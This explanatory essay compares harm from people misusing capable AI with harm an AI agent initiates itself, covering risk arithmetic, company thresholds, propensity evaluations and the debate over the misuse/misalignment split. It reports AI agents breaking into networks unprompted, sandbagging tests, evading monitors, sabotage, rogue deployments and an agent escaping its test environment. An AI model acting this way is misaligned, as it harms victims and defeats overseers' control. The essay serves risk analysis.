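# When an AI's own agency adds risk beyond human misuse of the same capability

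## What is being compared when only the attacker changes?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do dangerous things, such as finding a way into a protected computer network. A person may use such a system to attack someone, or the system may do the harmful thing itself while working on something else, without anyone having told it to. Writers on AI risk usually treat these as separate subjects. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), for example, puts cyberattacks under "malicious use" and the loss of human control over AI under "malfunctions".

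Yet the AI system, the target and the target's defences may be the same in both cases. A company that already has to keep out criminals using a capable AI system can fairly ask how much worse off it is because such a system might also break in unprompted. Answering that means changing only the attacker, which requires careful wording.

### The terms

A *capability* is what a system can do, whoever decides to use it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, call capabilities sources of risk rather than risks, because harm also depends on who acts and how well the target defends itself. Harm depends on *tools* too, which are the functions through which a model acts on the world, such as sending an email or running a program. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 such tools, points out that the underlying model determines the tendency to misbehave,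 but the available tools determine whether that tendency leads to harm. Holding capability fixed therefore means holding tools and permissions fixed. Comparing a criminal who has a full set of hacking software with an AI system confined to a spreadsheet would mostly measure the effect of the software rather than the effect of changing the attacker.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools over many steps. Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the literature in *Defining AI Agents* and found no agreed definition of the term. OpenAI's definition emphasizes finishing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's emphasizes that the model directs its own process and tool use. Both are consistent with the definition used here.

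*Autonomy* and *agency* are easier to confuse. Autonomy is carrying out long tasks without step-by-step human input. Developers can largely choose how much of it a system has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats it as a design decision separate from capability and grades it by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Agency is pursuing goals, including by choosing aims or means that no person specified. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes much the same distinction, associating agency with purposeful action and autonomy with freedom from human intervention.

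An agent can have a lot of autonomy and very little agency, for example if it spends all night copying files exactly as instructed. An agent that must ask before every action has little autonomy, but it shows a lot of agency if it keeps proposing actions that serve an end nobody requested. "Choosing" and "aim" describe behaviour here and imply nothing about awareness.

*Misuse* means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by which actor has the bad intent. It has a third category, mistakes, in which the system causes harm without knowing that it will, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know the line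 needs maintenance. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that people stretch "misalignment" to cover everything from a made-up fact to the deliberate evasion of oversight. The narrower sense is the useful one for comparing attackers, since an agent entering the wrong network by mistake is closer to an accident than to an attack.

Last, a *chokepoint* is a step that many routes to harm must pass through and where a defender can place a control. The login check on a company's network is one, because attackers must get past it whether they steal a password, guess one or trick an employee.

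### Who chose the aim, and who did the work

When people talk about "AI attacks", they tend to conflate who chose the harmful aim with who carried out the steps. Suppose someone or something breaks into a company's network and copies the customer records.

In the first case, a criminal wants the records and uses an AI system as a tool. The system explains error messages and drafts a deceptive email, but the criminal decides what to try next and does it. In the second, the criminal tells an agent to get the records, and the agent plans the intrusion, breaks in and takes them while the criminal sleeps. In the third, there is no criminal. An analyst at another firm, who would be appalled by a break-in, asks an agent for a report on the company's market share. The agent finds that the best figures are behind the company's login, breaks in, and takes the customer records to improve its estimate.

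| Case | Who chose the harmful aim | Who carried out the steps | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | A person | Mostly the person | Human-directed |
| Directed agent | A person | The agent | Human-directed |
| Unprompted agent | The agent | The agent | AI-directed |

The second case causes confusion because, from inside the victim's network, it may look just like the third, with software working at machine speed and no human at a keyboard. But a person picked the aim, so it remains *human-directed harm* even though the agent carried out every step. *AI-directed harm* is harm whose aim or decisive step came from an agent and not from any person. The step must be decisive because any agent with a long task makes many small choices that nobody spelled out. The decisive step is the choice that turned a harmless job into a harmful one, which in the third case was the decision to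 go past the login.

A psychological experiment used nearly the same set-up. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave about 160 people one of three stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. In the first, the user ordered the hacking. In the second, the user asked only for money, and the system chose to hack the accounts. In the third, the system set itself the goal of gaining influence and hacked the accounts to pay for it. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the loss.

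When the user had ordered the crime, the user scored 82 and the AI 62. When the user had asked only for money, the order reversed, with the AI at about 80 and the user at 51. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference (78 for the AI and 48 for the user). These are British and American volunteers' judgments of fictional cases, so they are evidence about blame but not about how often such things happen. They suggest that the line between the second and third cases matches an intuition people already have, and that an agent choosing a criminal means to an innocent end belongs with an agent choosing its own end, as in the table.

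Two questions with two answers each make four combinations, but the table has only three. It leaves out the case where an AI system chooses the aim and gets a person to do the work. Shah and colleagues raise a version of this, in which a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model. If the person knowingly agrees, both have chosen the aim, and the case is a mixture. Deliberately vague instructions ("get me those figures, I don't care how") can also make a case hard to classify. A later section covers the dispute over whether categories with such unclear boundaries are useful. For counting, it is enough that clear cases exist on both sides.

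### Counting the harm

To compare attackers, one needs a common measure. The usual one in risk analysis is expected harm, the average yearly damage over many imagined repetitions of the same year:

**expected harm = number of able actors × attempt rate × chance of success per attempt × damage per success**

The attempt rate is how often an actor able to cause the harm tries to do so. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used these four terms to model nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. They first estimated each term for a world without useful AI, then asked human and simulated experts how each would change as AI systems improved. Estimated harm with 2025 AI systems was higher than the no-AI baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. No single term drove the increase, since AI added attackers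 and attempts in some scenarios and made each attempt more effective in others.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) count actors and attempts per actor separately, although the total depends only on their product, because AI can affect the two for different reasons. It may tempt more people into attacking, and it may let each of them attack faster. The split is even more useful for AI agents, where the number of actors can be very large and the attempt rate very low.

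If an attack needs several steps to all work, its chance of success is the product of each step's chance, given that the earlier steps worked. Three steps at 50%, 20% and 10% give an overall chance of 1%, and cutting any one of them tenfold cuts the overall chance tenfold. A control at a step that every route includes therefore lowers the chance of success for every attacker who has to pass it, which is why Murray and colleagues recommend looking for such bottlenecks.

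Each feature that might set an AI attacker apart from a human one has to work through at least one of the four terms.

| Factor | Term it would change |
|---|---|
| Motive | Attempt rate: whether an able actor tries at all |
| Speed | Attempt rate; also chance of success, if the attack outruns the defenders' response |
| Scale | Number of able actors; also damage, if one success spreads to many victims |
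| Persistence | Chance of success, if one attempt can go on for longer; also damage, if the intruder is hard to remove |
| Evasion | Chance of success; also damage, if the intrusion goes unnoticed for longer |
| Chokepoints | Chance of success, downwards |

An analyst can easily count the same behavior twice. If an agent tries a login a hundred times, the analyst can count that as one persistent attempt or a hundred short ones, but has to choose one description and use it throughout.

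**All the numbers in this example are invented.** Suppose 1,000 people have the AI system and the skill to break into a certain kind of company. Each makes an average of 0.001 attempts a year, so together they average one attempt a year, and 1% of attempts succeed. Suppose ordinary users also start 1,000,000 agent runs a year with the same capability, where a *run* is one agent working through one task. For agents, we count runs instead of actors. Each run has a 1 in 10 million chance of making an unprompted attempt, and 1% of those attempts also succeed.

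| | Able actors | Attempt rate | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 0.001 a year | 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Unprompted agents | 1,000,000 runs a year | 0.0000001 a run | 0.1 | 1% | 0.001 |
| Total | | | 1.1 | | 0.011 |

If each success costs $10 million, people account for $100,000 of expected harm a year and unprompted agents add $10,000. The agents' share is $10,000 of $110,000, or about 9%.

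Suppose the companies then install a control that cuts the chance of success tenfold for both. Total successes fall from 0.011 to 0.0011 a year, but the agents' share stays at about 9%. As long as both sides have the same chance of success and do the same damage when they succeed, the agents' share of the risk depends only on their share of the attempts (0.1 out of 1.1). A shared control can therefore cut the added risk from agency tenfold in dollars without changing its share of the total.

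The agents' share of successes changes when something affects people and agents differently. If the control works against people but not agents, people's successes fall to 0.001 a year and the agents' share rises to half, though the total still drops by more than 80%. If the control works against both but the number of runs grows a hundredfold, to 100 million, agents make ten attempts a year to people's one, and their share is about 91%. This arithmetic doesn't establish which case is real, which depends on how well the control works against each attacker and how many runs there are.

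The formula has weak points, and some are worse for agents than for people. Jackson and colleagues observe that established frameworks for cyber risk assume human attackers and don't account for AI systems as attackers in their own right. They add that most models treat the terms as independent, which is rarely justified. Suppose the number of attempts people make and their chance of success both depend on how good AI gets, with two equally likely outcomes: 0.1 attempts a year with a 0.1% chance of success, or 1.9 attempts with a 1.9% chance. The averages are still one attempt and 1%, but expected successes rise from 0.01 to 0.018 a year because people make more attempts in the same outcome where each attempt is more likely to succeed.

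Agents running on the same model share its training, so they may all go wrong in the same situation. An average of 0.1 attempts a year could mean one attempt every ten years, or a thousand attempts in one year out of every ten thousand. Expected harm is the same in both cases if the damage from each attempt simply adds up, but a thousand intrusions at once may do far more than a thousand times the damage of one.

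Adding the risk from agents to the risk from people also assumes that agency doesn't change the risk from people, which may be false. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that agency might reduce misuse of AI systems of roughly human-level generality, because a system with its own aims may resist a criminal's orders, while a passive one will not. For less capable systems, it predicts that agency would aid misuse, since an agent can act by itself on whatever dangerous objective a person gives it.

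The 1 in 10 million figure is the one most in need of evidence. Crime statistics give a rough idea of how often people attack companies, but Murray and colleagues note that AI-directed harm lacks the usual baseline of a world without AI. Researchers have begun to test for the conditions behind such behaviour. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores AI systems on three factors, multiplies the scores, and compares the result with what the systems do in 400 simulated cases; the correlation was 0.57. This is a respectable start at ranking systems and situations by danger, but it does not give an attempt rate, because the researchers built the cases to contain risky conditions that ordinary work mostly lacks. If the true rate in ordinary work were 1 in 10 million, a random sample of 400 runs would have about a 1 in 25,000 chance of including even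 one attempt.

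## Which threat models assume a human attacker, and which depend on the AI itself?

Companies that train powerful AI systems use *threat models* to decide whether a system is dangerous enough to need special protection. A threat model describes who might cause a harm, by what route and against which defences. Companies use it to set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they plan to add safeguards. Some thresholds describe help a model could give to a person, some describe what a model could do by itself, and several cover both.

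OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (AI speeding up AI research). It covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has a "High" threshold for models that make an existing danger significantly worse and a "Critical" threshold for models that create an unprecedented danger. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July has four thresholds.

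| Company | Threshold | What a model must be able to do | Whose action it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology, High | Help a novice create a known threat | A person's |
| OpenAI | Biology, Critical | Help an expert create a new threat, or complete the whole process without human intervention | Either |
| OpenAI | Cyber, High | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Either |
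| OpenAI | Cyber, Critical | Attack well-defended targets in new ways, given only a general goal, or find and exploit unknown flaws in many of them unaided | Either |
| Anthropic | Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training | A person's |
| Anthropic | New chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need | A person's |
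| Anthropic | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Mainly the AI's |
| Anthropic | Automated research | Replace or greatly speed up top research teams | Either |

(The table leaves out OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds, which concern the pace of AI progress more than any particular attack.)

### Working alone is not the same as choosing to

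Several of OpenAI's thresholds include the phrase "without human intervention". The phrase describes autonomy, so a model would meet these thresholds even if a terrorist had chosen its goal.

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the Critical level for cyberattacks. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI concluded that the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A defender can infer that a criminal with full access to Astra could delegate most of an attack to it. The Critical rating likewise gives no evidence about whether Astra would start an attack unprompted.

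Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI comes closer to describing AI-directed harm, and much of it concerns how the AI is deployed rather than how capable it is. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for acting autonomously and covertly. The same model could therefore fall below the threshold when it helps with homework but above it when it writes the code that trains its successor. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside AI companies, because an AI system used throughout such a company could tamper with later models or with the evidence about their safety. The threshold also covers systems that somebody has deliberately directed towards sabotage, so it isn't purely about an AI's own aims.

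The law has pushed companies to treat AI-directed harm as a separate category. OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it sets a much lower bar for serious harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. It divides loss of control into three tiers. A second-tier model can do sustained work at about the level of a human expert and can reliably evade detection. A third-tier model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control.

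All three tiers describe what a model can do, not how often it does it. One second-tier example is a model that can exploit gaps in monitoring "if incentivized to do so". OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory and expects they may change substantially.

### What each kind of threat model has to estimate

When a threat model assumes a human attacker, the analyst starts with people's existing skills and estimates *uplift*, the amount by which an AI system raises a person's chance of causing a given harm. Uplift is relative to a baseline, and companies choose different ones. OpenAI compares a novice using its model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

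In the expected-harm formula, uplift can raise the chance of success, but its largest effect may be on the number of capable actors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people can already carry out some attack and another 100,000 have basic training in the field. An AI system that gives 1% of the second group the required skill doubles the number of people who can carry out the attack. The analyst still has to estimate how many of them would want to carry it out, which depends on the people and very little on the model.

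When a threat model assumes a human attacker, the attacker supplies the motive, so the tester can ignore the model's own inclinations. OpenAI runs its capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available supporting software, to approximate what a determined adversary could get the model to do.

When the attacker is the AI itself, the analyst needs to measure the model's *propensity*, its tendency to do something harmful when nobody has asked, and removing its refusals may change that tendency. Models can also behave differently in a safety test than in real use. OpenAI calls this "sandbagging" and lists it as a subject for further research. The analyst also needs to know which networks and files the model can reach and whose permissions it has, because an agent working in a company may already have the access that a criminal would have to obtain.

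The safeguards differ for the same reason. Against malicious users, OpenAI may argue that the model refuses harmful requests, that monitoring catches offenders early enough, or that only trustworthy people have access. Against a misaligned model, it may argue that the model cannot carry out the harm autonomously, has good values, follows instructions reliably, works under effective oversight, or lacks the necessary permissions. Some of these safeguards address only one of the two threats. Vetting users does little to stop a misaligned model from causing harm while it works for an honest user. A model that follows every instruction perfectly would pose no threat by itself, but it would also follow a malicious user's instructions.

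As models become more capable, the argument that they are safe has to rely more on what they tend to do. Anthropic expects that a developer can at first rely on its model being unable to do much damage, but will later need some mix of restricted access, monitoring, and evidence that the model doesn't tend to deceive or sabotage. Anthropic was already moving that way in February 2026, when it reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out confidently that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research (Anthropic, 2026). By then it had committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

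### Measuring whether an AI would try

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose 400 simulated cases came up earlier, tried to measure propensity along with capability. They borrowed the idea for their behavioural framework from criminology, where some theories explain a crime by a combination of motivation, ability and weak control. They divided each of their three factors into aspects they could test.

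| Factor | Aspects tested | Nearest term in the expected-harm formula |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over humans, sycophancy | Attempt rate |
| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy, cyber capability, weapons-related capability | Chance of success; damage |
| Monitoring evasion | Awareness of its situation, sandbagging, deception, persuasion, sabotage | Chance of success; damage |

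The evaluation tested 13 models on 29 tasks, mostly from existing benchmarks. The overall score is the product of the three factor scores, so a low score on any factor pulls it down. A model with very bad motives but no ability therefore scores low, as does a highly capable model with no inclination to misbehave.

They then built 20 scenarios with 20 variants each, covering unauthorized self-modification, sabotage of rival agents, hidden objectives, and collusion between AI systems. A run counted as a failure only if the agent achieved the harmful objective and a second AI model missed it when reading the record afterwards. Across the 13 models, the overall score correlated with the average failure rate at 0.84. The earlier figure of 0.57 comes from a harder task, predicting how a particular model does in a particular scenario.

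A correlation of 0.84 is strong, but 13 models is a small sample. The usual 95% interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.95, and it treats the models as unrelated even though five belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Capability alone did not explain the differences between models, which is the more interesting result for comparing attackers. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, yet Gemini failed more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a difference in evading monitors. Qwen models with step-by-step reasoning switched on were more capable than the same models without it, and also scored worse on motive. All these models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the rankings matter less than the finding that skill and inclination can vary independently.

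The score falls short of an estimate of expected harm. It omits the number of agent runs, and its factors are test scores, not probabilities, so doubling the motive score needn't mean twice as many attempts. The failure rates combine how often a model tries with how often it succeeds undetected. A model that tries in half its runs and succeeds undetected in a tenth of those attempts has a failure rate of 5%, as does one that tries in 5% of its runs and always succeeds undetected. A company would want to respond differently to those two models.

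Some of the failures were also probably not AI-directed. In one published example, an agent short of memory shuts down a competing program to finish its task, a harmful method it was at least partly free to choose. In another, the agent's standing instructions already contain the forbidden act, so a person had chosen the aim and the test mostly measured obedience. A later section covers whether agents break rules under less leading conditions.

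METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assessed the risk of a *rogue deployment* at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A rogue deployment is a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and shared non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. METR sorted its evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the safeguards).

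METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had all three needed for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to detect it and shut it down. It expected the robustness of possible rogue deployments to grow substantially within months.

One way to study whether an AI could go rogue is to assume that it wants to. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic, told to imagine being an evil Claude and look for a way to launch a rogue deployment without getting caught. Such an exercise can measure how good a company's defences are against an AI that wants to escape them, but not whether the company has such an AI.

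METR can draw on cases of agents misbehaving as evidence of motive. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 25 cases involve both overreach, where an agent knowingly went beyond its task, and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR judges that routine monitoring could have caught every case, had someone applied it. This is fairly reassuring, though an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to appear on the list. Calculating an attempt rate would also require a count of all the runs in which nothing happened.

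METR describes weaknesses in its report. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, companies could redact what they had shared, and METR sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. However, the companies had no approval rights over the report, and METR stands by its conclusions.

The *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A small rogue deployment that an engineer could shut down in an afternoon would not qualify. OpenAI's document for regulators uses a much broader definition, which includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The theft by the agent in the earlier example, which broke into a company's network to improve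 a market report, would be a loss of control only under OpenAI's definition. It probably wouldn't be a rogue deployment either, since the analyst knew the agent was running. Estimates of how likely "loss of control" is are therefore hard to compare without checking which definition each one uses.

### One capability under two headings

Cyber capability appears in both kinds of threat model. When an AI model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks, the company requires safeguards against misuse before releasing it and safeguards against misalignment before using it widely inside the company. OpenAI requires the misalignment safeguards because a model able to break into other people's systems might also break through the barriers and monitoring around itself, which OpenAI relies on to manage every other risk.

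In biology, a model at the High threshold needs security controls and safeguards against misuse, but none specifically against misalignment. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cyber is the only category that triggers misalignment safeguards. OpenAI may partly fill this gap through its work on "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a severe attack without human direction. It says that it may require a report on misalignment safeguards for models at the High level in any area, but it left long-range autonomy as a research topic because it considered the threat models too immature. Treating biology and cyber differently makes some sense, because a model that can coach a novice through laboratory work still needs a person to do that work, while one that can hack needs little more than a network connection. It makes less sense once the model can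 operate laboratory equipment, which is why OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology includes that ability.

Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, but its threshold for automated research covers both human and AI attackers. It requires arguments about outside users, malicious employees up to the chief executive, and the models themselves. Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development work and search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, among whom it counts both humans and AI systems.

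A correct total can include the same capability twice. Better hacking skills, for example, can make both a criminal's attempts and an agent's unprompted attempts more likely to succeed, and both increases belong in the total. Double counting means counting the same attempt twice, which is most likely to happen with an attack that a person orders and an agent carries out.

In the earlier invented example, people made one attempt a year and unprompted agents made 0.1. Suppose people now delegate half of their attempts to agents. An analyst of misuse counts one attempt a year. A colleague who studies autonomous attacks counts every attempt with no human at the keyboard, which gives 0.6: the 0.5 that people ordered and the 0.1 that were unprompted. Adding the two analysts' figures counts the delegated attempts twice, so the total is 1.6 attempts a year instead of 1.1, and the share that seems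 to come from AI acting by itself rises from 9% to 38%.

The company frameworks mostly avoid double counting because they don't add up attempts. Companies judge whether the remaining risk from each threat is acceptable, so a single finding about cyber capability can properly trigger two sets of safeguards. OpenAI also separates "Autonomous replication and adaptation", in which a model survives, copies itself and gathers resources, from its other categories. That category covers severe harm done without the capabilities that OpenAI tracks elsewhere, whether the model was following instructions or acting on its own initiative. Double counting is a greater danger when someone needs a single total. Anthropic promises an overall assessment in each of its risk reports, and anyone making one has to decide where to count attacks that people order and agents carry out.

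OpenAI has since started to plan for human attackers and misaligned AI together. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company needs to go beyond its current framework, because misaligned behaviour is more dangerous in a model that can carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, and estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, sets safeguards according to where the model is used: sealed test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use it, and protection against both misuse and misalignment when the public uses it.

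## Is the line between misuse and misalignment worth drawing?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts AI risks by who bears primary responsibility, which puts misuse and misalignment in separate categories. Some researchers think the distinction is of little use. Ngo proposed dropping it in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), a talk based on research at OpenAI and offered as a provocation.

### After the first step

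Ngo says that people have mostly used AI systems as tools, but as the systems become agents, misusing one will basically mean telling it to go and do something by itself. A misused agent and a misaligned one will then look the same in many ways, "except for the very first bit".

Ngo's argument compares two of the three break-ins described earlier: the criminal's agent, which steals customer records on orders, and the market analyst's agent, which steals them unprompted. The comparison holds up well inside the victim's network, since both agents have the same skills and face the same login. It is less informative about a criminal who uses AI only for advice and does the work in person.

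In the expected-harm formula, the first step determines how many actors can attack and how often they try, and what happens afterwards determines their chance of success and the damage they do. If Ngo is right, human misusers and misaligned AIs differ only in how many attempts they make, so who starts an attempt matters for preventing it but not for stopping it from succeeding.

In the earlier invented example, people made one attempt a year, unprompted agents made 0.1, and 1% of all attempts succeeded. Suppose a government can pay for only one of three measures. Vetting users would cut people's attempts by 90%, better training would cut unprompted attempts by 90%, and stronger logins would cut every attempt's chance of success by 90%.

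| Measure | Cut in successful attacks if agents make 0.1 attempts a year | Cut if agents make 10 attempts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting users | 82% | 8% |
| Training the model | 8% | 82% |
| Stronger logins | 90% | 90% |

The government can choose the logins without knowing anything about the attackers, but if the logins are too expensive, it has to know whether people or unprompted agents make more of the attempted attacks.

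Ngo also argues that researchers who try hard to prevent misuse will do much of the same technical work as those who try to prevent misalignment. In the talk, Ngo presents four pairs of corresponding problems.

| Worry about a misaligned AI | Matching worry about people | What the two have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour needs monitoring | Users' behaviour needs monitoring | Much of the monitoring system |
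| It may only pretend to share its developers' aims | Someone may have planted a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour | Certain inputs radically change what the AI does |
| AI systems may pass each other hidden messages | Someone may *jailbreak* a model, wording a request so that it breaks its own rules | An input gets an AI to do something bad |
| A rogue AI may seize power | People may use AI to concentrate power | Someone or something gains power illegitimately |

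Some of these pairs are closer than others. Monitoring software that flags a break-in can flag it whoever gave the order, and a test that searches for inputs that flip a model's behaviour could find a backdoor or a pretence. Jailbreaks and hidden messages are less alike, because a jailbreak has to overcome a model's training to refuse, while an AI that receives a hidden message may cooperate willingly. In that case, the main problem is that humans can't read the message.

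The post *AI-enabled coups* supports pairing rogue AI with concentrated power. It says that its accounts of how a small group could use AI to seize power mostly carry over "like-for-like" to AI takeover, and that many safeguards help against both. One is to audit models for secret loyalties. A secretly loyal model serves one person's aim while deceiving everyone else, so an auditor would look for it in much the same way as for a model with hidden aims of its own.

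Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment because they say defences against bad human actors differ significantly from defences against bad AI actors. Their lists of defences overlap more than this suggests, since both include monitoring and limits on access. A company limits which people can use the model to prevent misuse, and limits what the model can reach to guard against misalignment, as it would for an employee it didn't trust. The clearest differences are in prevention. Shah and colleagues want to use AI to improve human oversight, so that developers don't accidentally reward a model for answers that only look right. This could make a model less likely to attack unprompted, but it wouldn't change a criminal's motives.

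### Which people, and which AI?

Ngo's policy objection is that "misuse" and "misalignment" each cover threats that call for very different responses. Ngo points out that military programmes have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, although people usually discuss these weapons with terrorists in mind. Publishing a capable model's weights looks dangerous if the worry is terrorists, because they can download it. States will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes it, while open models may help others build defences, so someone who worries mainly about states might want more open models.

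The conclusion can flip depending on who accounts for most of the expected harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model improves defences enough to cut every attacker's chance of success by a fifth, but also increases terrorists' attempts. If states account for 90% of the expected harm beforehand and terrorists for the rest, publishing reduces the total unless terrorists' attempts rise to more than 3.5 times their earlier number. If terrorists account for 90%, an increase of about 28% in their attempts cancels the benefit.

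States and terrorist groups both consist of people, so the example shows that "misuse" is too coarse a category for deciding whether to publish a model, not that misuse and misalignment are the same. Ngo makes a similar point about misalignment, where it matters a great deal whether the misaligned AI is on a server in the Bahamas, on a company's servers with a million users, or in use throughout a major military. For policy, an actor's size may matter more than whether it is human or AI. People who fear small actors worry about AI spreading too widely, while those who fear large ones worry about it being too centralized. Ngo would like a frame that covers both concerns, partly to keep AI safety from splitting into two political camps.

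Ngo proposes the frame of a *misaligned coalition*, a group of humans and AI systems trying to grab power in illegitimate ways. Terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations are examples. Ngo argues that defenders mostly don't need to know whether the humans or the AI systems are in charge, and that perhaps nobody inside the coalition will know either.

This works well for attempts to seize power but badly for the case of the analyst's agent. The analyst wanted a report, and the agent broke in to get better figures for it. Neither was seeking power, and the analyst would have stopped the break-in if asked, so it is hard to call them a coalition.

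Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes a similar real case, in which an agent powered by OpenAI's models pursued a cybersecurity benchmark so aggressively that it escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* grants that the agent was in some sense only doing what it was told. It still calls the agent misaligned, arguing that misalignment was always going to look like this, with someone setting a goal and the AI pursuing it by means that nobody wanted. Anyone who looked only for coalitions grabbing power would miss such cases.

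### Harms without an attacker

*Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) objects that many bad outcomes don't come from any one party's values. In Grace's example, Bob is deciding whether to let an AI system plan strategy for his business, which will thrive with the system and struggle without it. Bob suspects that if everyone does this, AI systems will control everything within several hundred years, but he buys it anyway, much as businesses buy petrol vehicles while believing in climate change. Eventually the AI systems put all the resources in the universe into keeping 21st-century businesses nominally successful.

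The outcome sounds like misalignment because it satisfies the AI systems' strange values, but it also sounds like misuse because people like Bob knowingly chose it. Legislators who left the decision to Bob may simply have made a mistake. Grace argues that the outcome depended on both Bob's choice and the AI's aims, and that this is a natural way for an economy to destroy the future.

*Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* makes a related complaint about existential risks ("x-risk"), meaning risks to humanity's survival. It argues that most of this risk is structural, like climate change. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. Calling the result "misuse" suggests a supervillain, while calling it an "accident" understates the responsibility of careless developers.

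Several people who replied to the post didn't see why "accident" should excuse anyone, since people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. One of them defended a narrower distinction, between an AI doing what its designers specifically intended and an AI doing what they never wanted. Another said that if a would-be dictator fails to control the AI meant to bring him to power, the resulting disaster is an accident, because his plans make no difference to what happens. Under the definition used here, the harm would similarly count as AI-directed, since the AI chose the decisive step.

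The expected-harm formula doesn't apply to Bob. He attacks nobody, so there are no attempts to count and no chance of success to estimate, and a better login wouldn't stop him. Grace's argument therefore shows that misuse and misalignment don't cover everything. Some people who use the terms already accept this. Shah and colleagues, for example, have a separate area for structural risks and say that their areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. Cases like Bob's don't bear on how a human attacker compares with an AI attacker.

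### Could people be dangerous enough on their own?

Another argument for playing down the line is that people with sufficiently capable AI could cause a catastrophe even if the AI had no agency of its own. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) develops this argument for artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that outperforms humans at virtually any cognitive task.

*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) treats loss of control as a special case of "too much concentrated destructive power". Nielsen argues that ASI, by speeding up science, might uncover "recipes for ruin", technologies that are cheap, easy to make and able to end humanity. This argument does not require an AI with aims of its own. A deep understanding of nature can always serve good and bad ends. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to much of modern medicine and computing, but also to nuclear weapons. One company's safeguards would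 not help for long, because armed forces and others would build models without them. Some people would also want to use a recipe for ruin. The leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, went from predicting the apocalypse to trying to bring it about.

The argument is especially useful for AI systems that are highly capable but bad at acting on their own, because a person can supply the missing plans and judgment. AI systems are already moving past that stage in cybersecurity, as OpenAI's Critical rating for its model GPT-6 Astra indicates.

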